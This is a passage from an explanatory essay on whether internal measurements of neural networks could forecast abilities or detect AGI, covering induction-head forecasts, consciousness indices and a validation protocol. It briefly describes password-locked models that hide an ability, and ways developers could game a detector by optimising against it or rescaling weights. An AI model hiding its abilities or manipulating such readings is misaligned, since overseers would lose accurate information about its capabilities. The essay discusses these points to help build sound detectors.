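However, the settings leave some variation unexplained. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares language models at several sizes, with ten models at each size that differ only in their random seed. The same ability appeared at different times in different runs, and it never appeared in some of the small models. No formula based on the settings can predict such differences, so an internal measure could be useful here.

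### A forecast for each training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict these differences in timing for induction. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. He counted the ability as present once the loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence was at least 2 lower than on the first, in two consecutive checks. A difference of 2 means the model typically gives the right token about seven times as much probability in the second copy as in the first. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

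Howe's signal relies on an earlier step in induction. In the "Mrs Dursley" example, an attention head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it. The induction head uses this record to find "Dursley" as the token that followed the first "Mrs". Because the induction head needs the record, the previous-token head is likely to form first. Howe's alarm goes off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer directs at least 10% of its attention, by his score, to the preceding token.

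The alarm came before the ability in all 30 runs, with a median lead time of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means the two orders match exactly).

Howe compared this with the best alarm he could build from the training loss, choosing its threshold with knowledge of the results. The loss alarm ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. He had planned to compare the two alarms by rank correlation alone, and he reports that the internal signal did not beat the loss alarm on that measure. The lead times show that this was a poor criterion, because an alarm that goes off during the event can still rank runs perfectly. But Howe seems to have chosen the loss threshold for its ranking, and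 a threshold that the loss crosses sooner might have given more warning but been less accurate.

Next he turned the alarm into a forecast with a time window. He used half of the runs to measure how much the delay between alarm and ability varied, then chose a window that should contain about 90% of new cases. The forecast was that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Before training began, someone who knew only the settings and the earlier results could have forecast that it would appear between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The internal signal therefore narrowed the window from 1,750 steps to 300, but it did so late in the process.

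To count false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that would never acquire induction. Ten trained on the same language without any repetition, so induction would not have helped them, and five had only one layer, which makes induction impossible in this design. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

He then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly, and trained new networks to test it. He later changed the rule, as explained below, and ran a third such test.

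| Test | What was new | Forecasts that were right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | Learning rate | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

Howe had set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 for the first blind test. The results are impressive, but the samples are small. A method that is right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in 20 attempts.

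### Two repairs to the rule

Howe also looked for a case in which his own rule would fail. In his first language, a previous-token head is useful only for induction, so its appearance is a reliable sign that induction will follow. He then constructed another language, in which the preceding token helps to predict the next one even without repetition, and trained ten networks that could not acquire induction. The rule wrongly predicted induction in all ten. A component that is necessary for an ability can also serve other purposes, so its presence doesn't guarantee that the ability will follow.

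The repaired alarm required both the previous-token head and a slight improvement on repeated sequences at the same check. It never went off in the ten blocked networks. In the ten networks that acquired induction, the alarms came in the same order as the acquisitions, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Because the second sign is behavioural, the repaired alarm detects the first small gains in the ability as well as the machinery behind them.

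The fixed delay failed too. When Howe halved the learning rate, which is the step size η in the update rule, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long. An average gap of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200, far outside the forecast window. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. However, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time the ability took to appear, with a median of 84% over 80 runs. This makes sense if a change of settings slows the whole process, since both times then grow by the same factor. Howe's revised rule, used in the third blind test, is that induction will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step when the alarm went off.

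The revised rule works under more conditions but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750-step range of the original 30 runs. So when the settings stay the same, the revised rule adds little to what the earlier runs already show about timing. It is useful mainly in new settings, but Howe didn't test it there against the formula by Aoyama and colleagues or a refitted version of that formula.

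With the combined alarm counted where it was needed, none of 33 networks without the ability set off a false alarm. This result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Howe recommends using the combined alarm with the proportional window, but he seems not to have tested that exact combination blind.

### How far to trust the result

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, and he ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. He stored his plans and rules in his own public code repository before generating the data, but no third party held them. No independent replication of the forecasts appears to have been published.

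Other evidence supports the order of events, though not the forecasts. Howe examined public checkpoints of three families of language models. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when the model still gained nothing from repetition. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) finds the same order in two Pythia models, where the score for previous-token attention jumped from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000 and induction followed within the same period.

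These public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because there was no difference in timing for an internal signal to predict. All five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, as the formula predicts for models with the same batch and context sizes.

### A label-free signal that failed

Before turning to language, Howe tested many possible alarms on 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and others on recognising handwritten digits. In some runs he changed the training method, which shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100. These runs show how such changes affect an alarm.

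In ordinary digit runs, an alarm that combined several internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before grokking. The alarm failed when Howe built it on ordinary runs and applied it to the altered ones. It had relied partly on the total size of the weights to keep false alarms low, and his interventions held that size at values where ordinary networks never grok. A probe for the relevant content in the activations still worked on the altered runs but was more prone to false alarms. On modular arithmetic, no alarm kept false alarms within the 5% limit, because some networks that never grokked showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones did before they grokked.

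The most promising candidate was a spectral signal, based on how the variation in a network's activations is spread over different directions. It could be computed without labels, which an AGI detector would probably require because nobody has an answer key for general intelligence. In the first evaluation, the signal's lead time was 34,200 steps. In Howe's preplanned confirmation test, it raised false alarms in new networks that had learned the wrong structure. Closer inspection showed that it had mostly been detecting his interventions. Because some of these also made grokking happen earlier, the signal had looked like a sign of the ability.

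Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer also proposed spectral warning signs in 2026, including an analogue of heat capacity, and found precursors in four kinds of transition. According to Howe, they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with a simple baseline. Their indicators are different quantities from Howe's, so the failure of his signal doesn't show that theirs are wrong, but his also looked excellent until he tested it on new runs.

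### Forecasting from smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give small models extra training on a task, called fine-tuning, to predict whether a larger, still untrained model will be able to do it. A model that fails a task when it sees a few examples in its input may succeed after fine-tuning on thousands. With fewer fine-tuning examples, only stronger models succeed.

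Suppose models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.2 on ordinary text after fine-tuning on 4,096 examples, at 2.1 after 512 examples, and at 2.0 after 64. Each reduction by a factor of eight lowers the necessary loss by 0.1. Extending the pattern to the eight examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gives 1.9, so a future model with a loss of 1.9 should start to succeed without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues use a slightly more flexible version:

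score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

*D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

They fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights. Nearly all of these checkpoints performed at chance. They then compared the forecasts with results from models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. To measure lead time, they removed the strongest small checkpoints one by one until the forecasts failed.

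| Task | Training compute at onset, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from even weaker models failed, and one forecast for the mathematics problems missed narrowly, although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded. The study was not blind, because the larger models already existed and Snell and colleagues compared different versions of the formula on the same four tasks.

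They also made a forecast for APPS, a programming test on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They expected the ability to emerge at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data. The success criterion can also be generous. By their conversion, a loss only 0.15 lower corresponds to a model more than four times as large, so a forecast could miss the model size by a factor of nearly three and still count as a success.

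This method is behavioural because it measures only answers and losses. It needs no knowledge of the mechanism, but it needs a named task with training examples. The same is broadly true of other work on predicting larger models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one method that runs enough attempts to measure even very low success rates in small models. A second method predicts the loss on one collection of text from the loss on a different collection, for models with up to about 20 times the training compute. An internal measure would also have to compete with these methods.

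### Signals that added little

Some studies looked for a useful internal signal and found that simpler information was as good or better. *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (Chachamovits, 2026) examined whether certain geometric features of a model's activations could help predict its answers. In the title, "phase" refers to angles between pairs of coordinates, and "transition" means a change of answer between two prompts, not a change during training. The model read an official record of a project's status and a conflicting, unverified notice, which some prompts repeated up to six times. The features were meant to help predict when the model would give a status other than the official one.

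Chachamovits fixed the method before scoring 1,136 cases. The baseline already used the prompt, the model's uncertainty and other information from the model's activations. It gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one 79.9% of the time. Adding the new features raised this to 80.0%, a gain of 0.09 percentage points, but the rule required at least 5. The 99% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.46 to +0.69 points. The gain was even smaller for a smaller model.

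The second study predicted changes in answers between prompts. Only one of the 15 feature versions beat the baseline's average score, by 0.03 points, and none met the conditions for further testing. This study is weaker evidence because Chachamovits applied selection conditions that differed from the original plan, and earlier results had shown that any gains were tiny. But the first study is a good example of a fair test with a negative result, because a score of 80% might have looked like a success for the geometry without the strong baseline.

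Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, counted sudden internal changes in 75 training runs of image-recognition networks with 18, 50 or 101 layers. A change counted if the separation between image classes in the network's activations moved by more than 5% of its starting value between consecutive measurements. The study tried to predict each network's final accuracy rather than the arrival of an ability. The table compares how well the count and the number of layers predicted that accuracy. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship between the predictor and accuracy.

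| Image set | Number of changes | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.84 | −0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.87 | −0.86 |
| TinyImageNet, a harder set | −0.45 | −0.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C, with distorted test images | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Networks that went through more internal changes tended to be less accurate, so we can't treat each change as a step towards greater ability. On CIFAR-10, depth predicted accuracy better than the number of changes did, and among networks of equal depth the count had almost no relation to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the count still helped predict accuracy after a simple adjustment for depth, but not clearly after a stricter one. The link between the count and accuracy was also weaker on the two harder datasets. On TinyImageNet, one reason may be that the count had little room to vary. Jithendrakumar measured every five epochs for 50 epochs, so the count could hardly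 exceed ten, and all three kinds of network averaged between 6.6 and 8.6.

Internal signals did help in a much larger study, *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026), which trained 23,788 small image networks for 15 epochs each and set aside 20% of the configurations for a final test. Data from the first five epochs, combined with the training settings, explained 92 to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. Adding information about the weights and their updates to the ordinary loss and accuracy curves improved predictions on every task, although the gain ranged from negligible to substantial. This study also did not test whether such signals can predict when an ability will appear.

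### The need for repeated events

All the forecasts that researchers could score were about outcomes they could recognise by a fixed criterion, and that had occurred many times or could be produced again. Even for induction, choosing the criterion took several attempts. Howe first defined the event as the point where a run reached half its highest score, but a single outlier late in one run distorted the result. He could correct the definition because he had many other runs and knew what induction looks like.

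Howe notes that leading laboratories train each large model only once, so they have no collection of comparable training runs even for an ordinary skill. They could build one from smaller models if the skill appears in those models, but they couldn't do this for AGI because there is no agreed example of it at any size.

There are also no negative cases for general intelligence. Howe could prevent induction by removing repetition from the text or a layer from the network, and he knew the rest of the run was nearly unchanged. Nobody knows what to remove from a large model's training so that it acquires all the usual skills but not general intelligence.

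## What it would take to validate a detector

Neurologists have faced a similar shortage of cases in which the answer is known for certain. A person with severe brain damage may be conscious but unable to speak or move on request, so a doctor who relies on responses can mistake them for unconscious. In 2013 researchers proposed detecting consciousness with a number calculated from the brain's electrical activity, which requires no response from the patient. A later study tested this measure on people who could say whether they had been conscious. The measure is probably the closest thing to a working detector of a mental property that uses internal activity rather than behavior.

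### An index that needs no response

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) rests on the idea that the regions of a conscious brain influence one another but don't all do the same thing. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) describe it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. A magnetic coil beside the head sends a short pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse a couple of hundred times and average the recordings. A program then estimates where and when the cortex responded and writes the result as a large table of ones (activity) and zeros (no activity).

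The program compresses this table much as a computer compresses a file. PCI is the compressed size after a correction for the proportion of ones. If only one spot responds, the table is nearly all zeros and compresses well. If every region responds in the same way, the table is repetitive and also compresses well. Only a response that is both widespread and varied gives a high PCI.

One volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 while awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the sleeping cortex, but the regions reacted so uniformly that PCI was still only 0.23. Casali and colleagues measured 52 people in 208 sessions:

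| People measured | Number | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Healthy, partly sedated | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Vegetative state (awake, with no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious (some deliberate behaviour) | 6 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Recovered enough to communicate | 6 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
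| Locked in (aware, but able to move only the eyes) | 2 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The sleeping and sedated volunteers also belong to the group of 32. Among healthy people, the highest unconscious value is far below the lowest waking one. That gap nearly disappears when the patients are included, because the lowest value from a minimally conscious patient is 0.32.

The ground truth was also imperfect. Casali and colleagues classified sleepers by sleep stage and anaesthetised volunteers by their failure to respond to gentle shaking, but an unresponsive person may still be dreaming. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.46 in dream sleep and reported a dream on waking.

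Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. Their benchmark group was 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, and whose own reports confirmed whether they had been conscious. Some had been conscious but cut off from their surroundings. The researchers looked for the cutoff that best separated conscious from unconscious states, and found one that made no errors. This result slightly overstates the index's accuracy, because the researchers chose and tested the cutoff on the same people.

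The patients who couldn't communicate were a fairer test. The cutoff classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7%. It also classified 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state as conscious. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't express. Nobody could ask them whether they were conscious, so some could be false alarms. The argument for trusting the index is that it made no errors on people with similar brains who could be asked.

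A detector for AGI would also be most valuable when the internal measure and the behaviour disagree. But researchers established PCI's credibility on cases where the two agreed. They could observe the same person both conscious and unconscious, and the person could tell them which was which.

### Phi and the unfolding argument

PCI grew out of the same research as integrated information theory, whose founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is a co-author of both studies. The theory has a measure, Φ (phi), which in principle applies to machines as well as brains. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Φ as the cause-and-effect structure that a system loses when split into parts in the least damaging way. A heap of sand has a Φ near zero because each grain does what it would do without the others. A high Φ means the whole influences itself in ways its parts could not.

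Under the theory, a network without feedback has a Φ of exactly zero and is unconscious, however useful it is. *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* gives deep-learning networks that label images or detect credit card fraud as examples. An earlier version of the essay, *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014), discusses a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. Finding the computer's Φ would require analysing its transistors, not the simulated neurons. According to the essay, the hardware would probably break down into many small parts with a low Φ, and simulating a brain is like simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. If so, Φ would be a property of the chips that run an AI model, not of the model's weights.

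Even small systems can behave identically but differ in Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) constructs three networks that give the same outputs and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states. The first has a Φ of 21.01, the second has a Φ of 3.64, and the third splits into two smaller systems with low Φ. According to the theory, the three differ in what they experience, if they experience anything.

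For example, a lamp that turns on or off with each press of a button can be built with either of two circuits. One stores the lamp's current state and feeds it back into itself, so that each press reverses it. The other has no feedback. It passes a record of each press along a chain of four units and works out from the whole chain whether the number of presses is odd. The two lamps would respond identically to the button for up to four time steps, and a longer chain would extend that time. Replacing feedback with a chain in this way is called unfolding.

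In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) turn this into an objection to every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. Experiments on consciousness depend on reports and other behaviour. Any network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same reports, and the same behaviour can come from a system whose Φ is zero or from one whose Φ is arbitrarily high. If the theory's supporters accept that the network without feedback is conscious, the theory is false. If they insist that it is unconscious, no experiment could support them, because the two networks would produce the same results in every experiment.

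The theory's supporters have never denied the mathematics. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out an earlier version of the theory, presents a conscious system alongside an unfolded "zombie" with the same behaviour. Supporters see such pairs as a consequence of the theory. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, add that the objection would exclude far too much, because it would rule out any theory that links the mind to how the brain processes information. They cite the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary robot Blockhead, which behaves like a person but processes information very differently, by looking up every reply in a vast table. They propose to test theories on people, using brain activity and first-person experience along with behaviour, and to leave aside systems very different from us for now.

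In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that if Φ can vary without affecting what people report, reports of experience are not reliable evidence, and that the theory's own axioms nevertheless start from such reports.

The defence by Usher and colleagues is reasonable as a plan for studying people. A measure that matches reports in healthy volunteers may well apply to a patient who can't speak. But the defence doesn't support a reading taken from a machine, because it depends on excluding machines.

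Block invented Blockhead to argue that a robot could behave exactly like an intelligent person and still have no intelligence. Anyone who proposes an internal measure of AGI has to decide whether to agree. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on what a system can do, two systems with identical behaviour are equally intelligent, so a detector that separates them must be wrong about one. Under Block's view, the detector could be right about both, but no test of behaviour could confirm it.

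In practice a detector needs to work only on systems that people build, and nobody could store Blockhead's giant table. This argument is weaker for detectors that measure feedback because, as Doerig and colleagues point out, networks with and without feedback have both reached superhuman scores in Atari video games.

### No positive case

Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of an AGI detector, because there are no agreed true cases of AGI. Waiting for one agreed case would help very little. Even if the detector had flagged that system, a detector with a sensitivity of only 5% would have had a 1 in 20 chance of flagging it too. Thirty hits out of 30 true cases would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is at least about 90%.

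People are an undisputed case of general intelligence, but most of the proposed measures can't be tested on them because they use a network's weights or loss surface, and a brain has no weights that anyone can read out. A measure like PCI might be adaptable to both brains and networks, since one can disturb either and compress the response. But PCI doesn't measure general intelligence, since it falls when a mathematician goes to sleep, even though she keeps her mathematical ability.

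Negative cases seem easier to find, since nobody thinks that a network trained to read handwritten digits is generally intelligent, but validation requires many of them. If a detector raises no false alarms in 30 trials, its false-alarm rate could still be close to 10%, because a detector with a 10% rate would raise none about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). Establishing a rate below 1% would take about 300 trials without a false alarm.

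The trials also have to be hard. A smoke alarm that stays silent in 300 empty rooms could still go off whenever someone makes toast. Similarly, an AGI detector has to be tested on systems that have many impressive skills but aren't generally intelligent. People disagree about which systems those are, so nobody can label the most informative test cases. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is AGI according to Brockman but possibly not according to Marcus.

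The best way to validate a detector is to test it on named skills, as Howe did with 33 networks that could not acquire the skill he was forecasting. This gives real error rates, but only for those skills. Using those rates for general intelligence assumes that general intelligence would show up in the metric the same way.

### The circle with behavioural tests

Without labelled cases, a developer might compare the detector with the best behavioural test available. If that test misclassified ten of 100 systems, a perfect detector would agree with it on only 90 and would look worse than a detector that made the same ten mistakes and agreed on all 100. The comparison therefore favours detectors that share the test's errors, and a detector that agreed with the test completely would add no information.

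Rejecting the test doesn't help either. If the detector signals general intelligence in a system that fails the test, its designers can say it detected intelligence that the test missed, and its critics can call the signal a false alarm. They would need other evidence to settle the matter.

PCI suggests a partial solution. Researchers calibrated it against people's reports, but it isn't redundant, because doctors use it on people who can't report. The counterpart in AI would be a model that has an ability but doesn't display it. Researchers can create one by training a model to answer a type of question correctly only if the prompt contains a password. They then know that the model has the ability even when its score is low. If a measure calibrated on ordinary models detected the ability without the password, it would provide information that the test score didn't. This method works well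 for a particular skill, because researchers can use the password to confirm that the model has it. It would work for general intelligence only if people already agreed that some model had it when given the password.

### How thermometers got their scale

Measuring temperature once involved the same circular problem. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer that has already been validated. The philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists overcame this problem without ever having a correct thermometer to copy.

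People first checked thermometers against sensation. They could feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, and the earliest instruments only had to put things in roughly the same order. Once an instrument had matched sensation in clear cases, people trusted it over their own hands in unclear ones. For example, a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

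The next step was to find fixed points, and early proposals included the melting point of butter and the temperature of a deep cellar. Even the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel, though the steam above it was steadier. But fixed points didn't determine the scale between them. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agreed at 0 and 100 °C, but when the mercury one read 50 °C, the alcohol one read about 44 °C and the water one about 26 °C.

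In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so at most one of them could be right. Air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he filled them to different densities. These results were evidence against mercury thermometers, but they didn't prove that air thermometers were correct. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then developed a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance.

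A proposed measure of general intelligence could go through similar steps:

| Thermometers | A measure of general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Put ice, warm water and boiling water in the right order | Put systems in the right order where nobody disputes it, such as ELIZA below GPT-4 |
| Find fixed points that anyone can reproduce | Publish reference checkpoints, and have several laboratories get the same readings from them |
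| Check that instruments of one type agree | Check that changes in the sample texts, the random choices or the hardware don't affect the reading |
| Compare different types | See whether measures based on different principles agree on new systems |
| Explain the quantity in a theory | Derive the measure from a theory that also predicts new observations |

This answers the objection that validation is impossible without a known positive case, but it doesn't make success likely. Ice always melts at about the same temperature, so people had a marker they could recognise without a thermometer. No known event happens whenever a system reaches a certain level of general intelligence, and a reference checkpoint only guarantees that laboratories are measuring the same system. People could also observe water freezing every winter, whereas the arrival of AGI can't be repeated.

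Thermometers came to agree with one another because they all measured a single quantity, temperature. Scientists had to discover that this quantity existed, and a search for general intelligence might instead find several loosely related quantities.

### Measures of size in disguise

Newer AI models are usually both larger and better at most tasks, so any quantity that grows with size will seem to track intelligence. Even the number of weights would pass the first step in the table, since it puts ELIZA, GPT-2 and GPT-4 in the right order.

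Researchers have to compare models of the same size to find out whether a measure detects anything besides size. Suppose a measure averages 10 in models with 1 billion weights and 20 in models with 100 billion, and the larger models score higher on tests. Its overall correlation with test scores will look impressive even if it detects only size, giving 20 for every model with 100 billion weights whether the model scores 40% or 80%. A stricter check is to train two networks of the same design for the same number of steps, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with the words in random order. The second network learns very little, so a measure of intelligence should give the two very different readings.

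Casali and colleagues made checks of this kind. The strength and location of the magnetic pulse had no significant effect on PCI in awake people, and a strong pulse during sleep activated more of the cortex without raising PCI much. They also compared each sleeping or anaesthetised volunteer with the same person awake, which kept brain size constant.

A measure that works at one network size may fail at another. Suppose the right threshold for some skill is 0.10 in networks with 1 million weights, 0.14 at 10 million and 0.18 at 100 million. If the pattern continues, the threshold will be 0.22 at 1 billion, but nobody will know whether it does until someone trains networks that large. Howe found that thresholds fitted on handwritten digits didn't work on modular arithmetic, and vice versa, even though both kinds of network were small.

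One reply is to test the detector on progressively larger networks, predicting the threshold for each size before training and abandoning the detector if a prediction fails. Researchers also tested PCI on intermediate groups, including brain-injured people who could communicate, before relying on it for patients who could not. A new population can still bring new problems. For example, Casali and colleagues warn that PCI may be inaccurate if the pulse hits a damaged part of the cortex. With networks, stepwise tests become very expensive near the size of the largest models, and the smaller models may all lack general intelligence.

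### Readings that change while the model stays the same

Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that some popular measures depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its input by *w*₁, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by *w*₂. If the correct answer to an input of 1 is 1, the squared error is

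loss = (*w*₁ × *w*₂ − 1)²

Multiplying *w*₁ by 10 and dividing *w*₂ by 10 leaves every answer unchanged, because the two changes cancel out. The shape of the loss surface around the weights changes a great deal:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ and *w*₂ | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Answer to an input of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Curvature in the steepest direction | 4 | 200.02 |
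| Loss after adding 0.1 to *w*₂ | 0.01 | 1 |

A detector with a curvature threshold of 100 would report that something had appeared in the rescaled network, although the network still computes exactly the same function. Many large networks contain parts that can be rescaled in the same way. Rescaling can also change measures based on activations, since the number that passes between the two weights is now ten times as large. The geometric dashboard's trace has a related weakness, because it depends on how people scale the features.

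The remedy is to use quantities that rescaling can't affect, such as the product *w*₁ × *w*₂ or the local learning coefficient. The low-loss settings around either network form a narrow strip along the curve *w*₁ × *w*₂ = 1. The strip is about seven times narrower at the rescaled weights, but its width shrinks with the square root of the tolerated loss in both places, so the coefficient is 1/2 for both. In a large network, however, researchers can only estimate the coefficient, and the random steps used to estimate it, if fixed in size, suit a wide strip better than a narrow one. The estimates can therefore differ between equivalent networks even though the coefficient is the same. Researchers can easily check for this by rescaling a network and measuring it again.

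### Training against the measure

AI developers might also try to influence a detector's reading, a problem that doesn't arise when a thermometer measures the weather. A company would want a high reading if it gained commercially from reaching AGI, as OpenAI would have under its old contract with Microsoft. It would want a low reading if AGI triggered strict regulation.

Once a measure *M* is public, a developer can include it in training:

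new loss = old loss − *c* × *M*

Each update moves the weights towards better predictions and also towards a higher reading if *c* is positive, or a lower one if *c* is negative. If there is a way to change *M* without changing what the model can do, training may well find it, and for curvature the rescaling trick does this without any training. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

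This can happen without anyone cheating. A laboratory that tries 50 designs and continues with the one with the most promising reading is also optimising for the measure. Some of that design's lead will be due to luck or quirks of the measure.

An auditor could keep the formula secret, but other researchers couldn't check it, and a developer who sees enough readings may work out how to change them. Using several different measures would make that harder. The strongest protection would be to measure something the ability requires, so that nobody could change the reading without changing the ability. Induction heads come close to this in small models, but even these models might develop another mechanism for the same job, which the measure would miss.

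### What an alarm would mean

Suppose that a detector has somehow passed all these checks, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that 1 in 100 of the systems it examines is generally intelligent. Among 10,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally intelligent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not generally intelligent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
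| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. Most are false because systems that are not generally intelligent outnumber those that are by 99 to 1. The absence of an alarm is more informative here, since only about 1 in 940 of the systems without one is generally intelligent.

In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of true cases, the chance that an alarm is correct is

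*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the chance that an alarm is correct from 15% to 65%. Adding a second detector with the original error rates could also help. If the two detectors' errors were independent, an alarm from both would be correct about 77% of the time. But if both were partly measuring size, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second alarm would add much less evidence.

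For AGI, nobody knows *b*. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is generally intelligent, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 95%, but if they started at 1 in 1,000, it should only rise to less than 2%. Two people could therefore agree on the detector's error rates, see the same alarm and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

### A protocol

Barez and colleagues report that researchers increasingly expect claims about the inside of networks to be reproducible and open to refutation. For a proposed detector, that would mean a series of tests that its designers could fail:

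1. **State the claim.** The designers publish the formula, the threshold, the ability it is meant to detect, the test that defines its onset, and the kinds of model it covers. If they promise lead time, they say how much.
2. **Count the cases.** They check that the planned runs will provide enough usable cases at every stage. Lam-Muir did this before tracking a probe through training, and found that the questions it could use kept dropping out as the model learned.
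3. **Test the instrument.** Two laboratories measure the same checkpoints, along with copies that have rescaled weights or renumbered neurons. The readings have to agree within a margin fixed in advance.
4. **Train the positive and negative runs.** At least 30 networks should acquire the ability and about 300 should not. Many of the 300 should be hard cases, with the same size, similar training and other new skills. This is affordable for small networks, as the study by Naik and colleagues shows.
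5. **Compare it with simpler predictors.** These include the number of weights, the training settings, the loss and ordinary test scores. The designers should tune them as carefully as their own measure.
6. **Run a blind test.** An outside group holds the frozen rule, trains new networks with different designs and data, and scores every forecast once. It then repeats the test at larger sizes without adjusting the threshold.
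7. **Try to fool it.** Another group receives the formula and tries to produce a high reading without the ability, and the ability without a high reading.

For a named ability, researchers could carry out the whole protocol on small networks now. The following results would count against the detector:

| Result | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| An equivalent copy of a network gets a different verdict | That the measure describes what the network does |
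| Networks that gain other skills set off the alarm as often | That the signal is specific |
| The loss or the training settings predict the onset as well | That looking inside is worth the effort |
| The signal comes at the onset or after it | That it gives a warning |
| The frozen threshold fails at the next size | That results from small networks apply to large ones |
| A group raises the reading without adding the ability | That regulators can rely on it |

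A detector with some of these failures could still support a narrower claim. For example, a detector that people can fool could still be useful to a laboratory that wants an accurate result. But the designers would have to withdraw the broader claim, and if they changed the threshold to fix a failure, they would need to run a new blind test.

A metric for general intelligence can't complete the fourth step, because nobody can supply the 30 positive runs. But it can still fail most of the other tests. Testing it on rescaled copies, on networks with a single narrow skill and against attempts to fool it requires no example of AGI, so its designers could try to refute it before any such system exists.
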